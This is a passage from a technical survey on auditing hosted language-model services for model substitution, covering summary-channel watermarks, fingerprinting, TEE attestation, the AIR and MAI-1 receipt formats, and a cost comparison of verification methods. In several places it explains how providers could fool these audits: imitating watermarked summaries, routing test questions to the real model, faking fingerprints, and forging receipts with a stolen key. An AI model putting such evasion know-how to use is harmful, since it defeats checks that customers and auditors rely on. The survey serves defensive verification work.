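The results also depend on which setups the auditor considers legitimate. Some providers use a setting that discourages the model from repeating itself. When the researchers left this setting out of their list of legitimate setups, the test flagged the developer's own service in 27% of audits of short answers. The one Qwen endpoint that documented an extra system prompt failed in 79% to 99% of audits. The list did include 4-bit weights, and the three Qwen endpoints that used them almost always passed, so a customer who has paid for uncompressed weights would need DiFR instead.

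### A hidden mark in the reasoning summary

Some services show a short summary of the model's reasoning next to the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how an auditor can use these summaries to check closed models without seeing the provider's servers after an initial setup.

During setup, the auditor assigns each model a secret list of about 30% of the tokens in its vocabulary. The auditor then trains a small adapter that makes the model use tokens from its list more often, but only in summaries. Later, the auditor counts the listed tokens in a summary and checks whether the count is normal for the advertised model. The answer itself carries no mark, and its quality hardly changed in the tests.

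The method detected an average of 97.5% to nearly 100% of substitutions, depending on the subject, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its lowest detection rate for any pair of models was 87.4%. The main tests used four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the models companies sell under their own names. The method detected compressed weights less consistently. For the smallest model, it caught only 3.6% of the summaries about code written by an 8-bit version.

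A determined provider can evade the check. In the most successful attack, the researchers trained a substitute on genuine summaries, and up to 63% of its imitations passed. A provider could also use the advertised model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer, since the mark is only in the summary. The method therefore suits a provider that has agreed to an audit and has something to lose if caught.

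### Which problems the weights would solve

**Special treatment for tests.** A provider that recognizes a test question can send it to the advertised model and serve everyone else from a cheaper one. Bruckner suggests rewording the questions but has not tested whether the fingerprint survives. API-TAIL uses ordinary prompts, which are harder to recognize. Zhang, Zhang and Qin also cite GhostPrint, which demonstrates that a weaker model can be trained to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

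An auditor with the weights can use DiFR to score answers that real customers have already received, instead of sending test questions, provided that someone has kept the prompts, answers and seeds. The provider cannot know in advance which answers the auditor will pick. However, customers lose some privacy because the auditor has to read their prompts.

Tests of a reseller use the developer's own service as the reference. If the developer switches that service to a smaller model, the reference changes too, so a comparison made that day cannot detect the switch. Comparison with older answers might reveal a change but not its cause. An auditor who holds the weights has a reference that the developer cannot change, but must still confirm that they are the weights the developer advertised and tested. A signed hash can establish this.

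Developers may not want to give anyone a copy of valuable weights. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the provider instead prove how far its answers to a random sample of requests depart from the claimed model's calculations. As with FlashProve-Next, the verifier does not need the weights or an exact match.

**Legitimate updates.** Developers often change a model without changing its name, which makes old fingerprints useless. Wu and colleagues therefore collected fresh answers from the official services in each round. An auditor can tell an approved update from an unapproved one if the developer hands over the weights of every approved version before releasing it. Whether customers should accept the update depends on their contract.

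Machines running the same unaltered model can produce different results, so an auditor who has the weights still needs a threshold for how much difference to accept. A provider whose changes stay below that threshold will pass.

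## Combining the layers in one record

Suppose a hospital asks its AI provider for evidence about an answer and receives three documents: a quote from a TDX server, a publisher's signature on version 4 of the model, and a health reading in which all five measures were green. All three documents can be genuine even if the provider produced the answer with version 3 on an unprotected server and the health reading is six weeks old, because nothing connects the documents to one another or to the answer.

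### Tying the pieces together

The hospital can send one nonce and require every piece of evidence to include it. This rules out a reading signed six weeks ago but, as with GPU reports, doesn't show that all the evidence came from the same machine.

The software in the TEE can add hashes of the health reading and the publisher's signature to the manifest that ties a GPU's report to the processor's quote, so that nobody can swap either one later. The software also has to hash the weights it loads and compare them with the signed files. Otherwise, the signature could belong to a model that the server never ran.

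The provider can use one quote for many answers. When the software starts, it can create a key pair inside the TEE and put the public key in the quote, then sign a record of each answer with the private key. Mihalcea (2026) has drafted a standard way to include such a key in attestation evidence. The server also has to prove that it holds the private key, since anyone can copy a public one.

Tsyrulnikov describes an attack that can work if a verifier doesn't compare the keys. An intruder copies the private key from a server, obtains a genuine quote from another machine, and signs false records that contain the second quote's hash. The signature and the quote are both valid, but the quote contains a different public key. If the intruder used the first server's quote instead, the keys would match, so the scheme works only if the private key stays secret.

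### The Entity Attestation Token

The common format for such evidence is the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a protected set of claims that is usually signed. Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues define it in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, which the IETF published as RFC 9711 in April 2025. Each claim has a number in the compact binary version, such as 10 for the nonce, 256 for the device's identity and 263 for whether debugging is on. No claim is compulsory, so each use needs a document, called a profile, that specifies the claims and signature methods.

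The token for a machine with several parts can contain submodules. A part with its own signing key, such as a GPU, can contribute a signed token, while a part without one appears as a plain set of claims under the outer signature. Lundblade and colleagues explain that nesting one token inside the other binds them together, which prevents the kind of swap described earlier for GPU reports. The verifier still relies on the outer signer to nest the right token.

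Submodules inherit nothing from the token that contains them, so a verifier can't assume that debugging is off on the GPU just because it is off on the processor. Neither the token's timestamp nor a nonce shows how old the measurements inside are, and some can be days older than the token.

### One receipt, field by field

Tsyrulnikov's Attested Inference Receipt (AIR) is an EAT profile for a single AI answer. The July 2026 draft has 16 required and two optional fields, and a receipt is usually smaller than a kilobyte.

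Suppose the hospital sent a nonce with its prompt and kept the prompt, the answer and the receipt. It now asks an auditor, who has neither the weights nor the training data, to check the receipt.

| Part of the receipt | What the auditor compares it with | Who backs it, apart from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the prompt | The hospital's copy of the prompt | The hospital |
| Hash of the answer | The hospital's copy of the answer | The hospital |
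| Nonce (optional) | The number the hospital sent | The hospital |
| Hash of the model | The hash in a signed test result | The organization that tested the model |
| Hash of the platform's attestation document | The document itself | Amazon for Nitro, Intel for TDX |
| Measurements of the software | The same measurements in that document, then the reference values | Amazon or Intel, and whoever reviewed the software |
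| Time | The time of an entry in an independent log, if there is one | The log's operator, or nobody |
| Receipt number | Numbers of earlier receipts, to find duplicates | Nobody |
| Issuer, model name, model version and policy version | Nothing that proves them | Nobody |
| Sequence number, running time and peak memory | Nothing | Nobody |
| Security mode | Nothing, but the auditor rejects "evaluation" receipts | Nobody |
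| Format, and method of hashing the model (optional) | The values the draft allows | Nobody |
| Signature | The public key in the attestation document | Amazon or Intel |

Tsyrulnikov classifies 12 of the 18 fields as self-asserted, which means the only evidence for them is the output of the provider's own software. The draft's sample receipt reports peak memory use of 0 megabytes, which is implausible for a running model, but it passes every check on the receipt itself.

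The auditor checks the signature before reading any field, then checks the attestation document's certificates, public key and measurements. On TDX, the measurements that usually identify the application are optional in the receipt, so the auditor should reject a receipt that omits them.

If every check passes, the auditor knows that reviewed software, on hardware that Amazon or Intel vouches for, reported this prompt, this answer and this model. The hashes alone do not show that the model wrote the answer, so the auditor has to rely on whoever reviewed the software for that. The model hash identifies only the files, so software that compresses the weights after loading them could run a different version under the same hash. The receipt also does not cover the GPU.

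The attestation document usually dates from the server's startup, so it doesn't show when the server produced the answer. The hospital can tell from the nonce that the receipt is new, but the auditor has to trust the hospital's claim that it chose that nonce.

To learn anything about the training data, the auditor has to look up the model hash in other records, such as a bill of materials. This works only if everyone hashed the same files in the same way. The draft allows a hash of one weights file, of several files joined together, or of a manifest that can also cover the tokenizer. These options can give different hashes for the same model.

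### MAI-1's all-or-nothing rule

Fields's MAI-1 would put three layers in one token: the hardware evidence, the health measures, and a receipt from a supply-chain log such as SCITT. Each layer is a submodule, a Merkle tree combines the submodules, and a key held in the TEE signs the root. Every answer comes with a smaller signed record, the decision receipt, which contains that root, the nonce and a hash of the answer. The decision receipt has no hash of the prompt, so it cannot show which question the answer belongs to.

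An outsider can't fully check the link between the receipt and the three layers, because Fields reserves the binding rules and the tree's construction for a private version of the specification. Two companies following the public text could compute different roots from the same evidence. The public text also uses claim numbers 8 and 13 for the device and its manufacturer, while RFC 9711 uses 256 and 258, so ordinary EAT software would misread those claims.

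MAI-1 treats a record as invalid if any layer is missing. This prevents a provider from hiding a failed health check by leaving that layer out. But the layers differ greatly in maturity. Cloud customers can already get hardware quotes, and NVIDIA signs the models in its catalog, while Fields reports no evidence that the health measures predict unsafe behavior. The hospital would have to reject a sound quote and a valid supply-chain receipt if the provider left out the stability figure. That figure is always zero for a model that has finished learning, so providers would probably just enter zero.

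Fields does not apply the rule consistently either. The interface lets a verifier request a single layer, although the resulting record would be invalid. The lowest of MAI-1's three levels, meant for research, allows the signing key to be outside a TEE, but another requirement makes any signature made with such a key invalid.

It would be better for each customer to decide in advance which layers it needs and to treat a missing layer as a failure. EAT already has a claim that could support this. It records the result of a comparison as success, failure, not run or absent.

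### Working systems and paper designs

Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, has written software that issues and checks AIR receipts. In February 2026 it tested the software on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and on Google servers with TDX, one of which had an H100. Only the Nitro version performs the complete check. On TDX, the receipt contains the hash of a quote generated at startup, and separate evidence covers the signing key. Under the draft's rules, such a receipt does not prove that the answer came from a TEE.

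Other receipt formats are competing with AIR. IETF's *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), an August draft, mentions two, one for the actions of AI agents and one for access decisions between machines. It leaves AIR to identify the environment that ran the model.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* proposes a record of what an agent did, who authorized it and what the outcome was. The system hashes the outcome and includes the hash and the verifier's nonce in a quote from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores and signs measurements. The verifier then gives separate verdicts on the action (authorized, unauthorized or indeterminate) and the machine's evidence (attested, contested or expired). An action can therefore be judged authorized even if the machine's model has changed.

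In his paper, Anton Sokolov tested this with software that imitates a TPM. The checks accepted a valid record and caught a changed model measurement, a replayed quote and a forged outcome. The model measurement was a stand-in value rather than the hash of a real model. The test shows that the binding works, but not that it is secure on real hardware.

Sun and Evans's composable attestation is a more general framework for systems that change often, in which the operator measures only the parts that change. It can combine the measurements using the Merkle tree described at the start, a merged signature, or an accumulator, which represents a set of any size in a value of fixed length. The paper gives algorithms but no implementation or experimental results. The framework requires the same components always to produce the same proof, so the proof cannot contain a fresh nonce. The operator would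 have to add one when signing, and even then the measurements of unchanged components could be old.

MAI-1 is a specification, and Fields keeps the architecture of its reference implementation private. Two systems described earlier, PAL\*M and the Attestable Audits prototype, have combined more of the layers on real hardware.

### Keeping a combined record usable

The parts of a combined record expire at different times. According to Fields, the data for checking an Intel quote is valid for 30 days and NVIDIA's signed results for 24 hours, so a record that contains both is out of date after a day. An auditor years later must check whether each part was valid when the provider gave the answer. The receipt's timestamp is weak evidence of this because it comes from the provider's server. An entry in an independent log at least shows that the receipt existed by a certain time.

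A record with evidence from several companies may need several verifiers. An EAT can contain a separate nonce for each verifier, but an AIR receipt can contain only one nonce and one attestation document.

When a provider updates its model, the hash changes, and the old signature, test result and health baseline no longer apply. Even with Sun and Evans's method, the new weights need a new safety test.

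Someone who sees the hashes in a log may be able to guess short answers, such as "benign" or "malignant". As with commitments, hashing a secret random number with the answer prevents this, but the auditor then needs that number too. Tsyrulnikov also points out that one signing key links all of a server's receipts. A provider can change keys regularly, though each new key needs its own attestation.

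The receipts are easy to store. At a kilobyte each, a million a day would take up less than 4 terabytes over ten years, the retention period that Fields gives for the EU AI Act. But an AIR receipt contains only a hash of the attestation document, so someone also has to keep the document, along with the certificates, revocation data and reference values from the same time. If the provider deletes the only copy of the document, nobody can check the hardware evidence again.

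A provider could also withhold a receipt. The hospital may not be able to detect this from the sequence numbers, because they restart whenever the server's software does, or from the log, because it contains only receipts that someone submitted. The hospital can protect itself by refusing any answer that arrives without a receipt.

### The methods compared

The overhead figures below come from the tests described in earlier sections. Those tests used different models, hardware and units, so the figures show only the rough scale.

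| Method | What it claims | What the verifier needs | Whom or what the verifier trusts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware quote | Known software started on a genuine chip | Reference values, certificates, a nonce | Chipmakers and the software's reviewers | Under 1% to 63% of throughput |
| Measurements in a TEE | These weights produced this answer, score or new model | Expected hashes | Chipmakers and the measuring software | 1.4% more time for fine-tuning, 198% for a single prompt |
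| Inference receipt | Attested software reported this model, prompt and answer | Prompt, answer, model hash, attestation document | The TEE's maker and the signing software | Usually under 1 KB per answer, plus the cost of the TEE |
| Signed health measures | The model's numbers were within their limits | The signed record | The measuring software and whoever set the limits | Unknown |
| Committed internal features | The advertised model processed this session | A library of test prompts and features | Whoever made the library | 2.1–18.5% more processing time |
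| Proof that a filter ran | This filter checked the answer | The filter's public code and a quote | The TEE's maker and the filter | 25–38% slower |
| Model signature | This publisher signed these files | The files and the publisher's identity | The publisher and the signing service | Under 0.1% of download time |
| Automatic training records | These inputs went into this training run | The signed records | The training platform or its TEE | From 0.4 seconds per run to almost 8% of training time |
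| Training transcript | This data and code produced the weights | Weights, data, similar GPUs | Its own tests, which can miss small additions | About 1.3% of the training computation, plus repeated segments |
| Training Witnesses | The recorded steps produced the weights | The records and final weights | The provider's recording program | Up to 19% more training time |
| Proof of training | The committed data produced the weights | Commitments and a proof | The cryptography and proving software | Roughly 1,000 times as long as each adapter training step |
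| Proof of a test score | The committed model gets this score | Test texts and a proof | The cryptography and proving software | 131 seconds per 512-token text, for 13 billion parameters |
| Proof of an answer | The committed model produced this text | Commitment, prompt, answer, proof | The cryptography and proving software | About 40 to 100 times the normal computation |
| Statistical check with weights | The answer fits these weights | Weights, prompts, answers, seeds | Its copy of the weights | One pass, three to five times as fast as generating the text |
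| Fingerprint without weights | The answers resemble the official service's | Answers from both services | The official service | About 21 cents per model |
| Supply-current monitor | The GPU is not training a model | A sensor and a clean recording of permitted work | Whoever supervised the recording | A sensor for each GPU |

Combining methods is most useful when they rely on different assumptions. A provider could attach a signed receipt to every answer and cryptographically prove a small random sample, as in the random audits described earlier. If someone stole a chip's signing key, every receipt might be false, but the proofs would still expose a substituted model. If proving an answer takes 100 times as much computation as generating it, proving one answer in a thousand would add about 10% to the provider's total computation.
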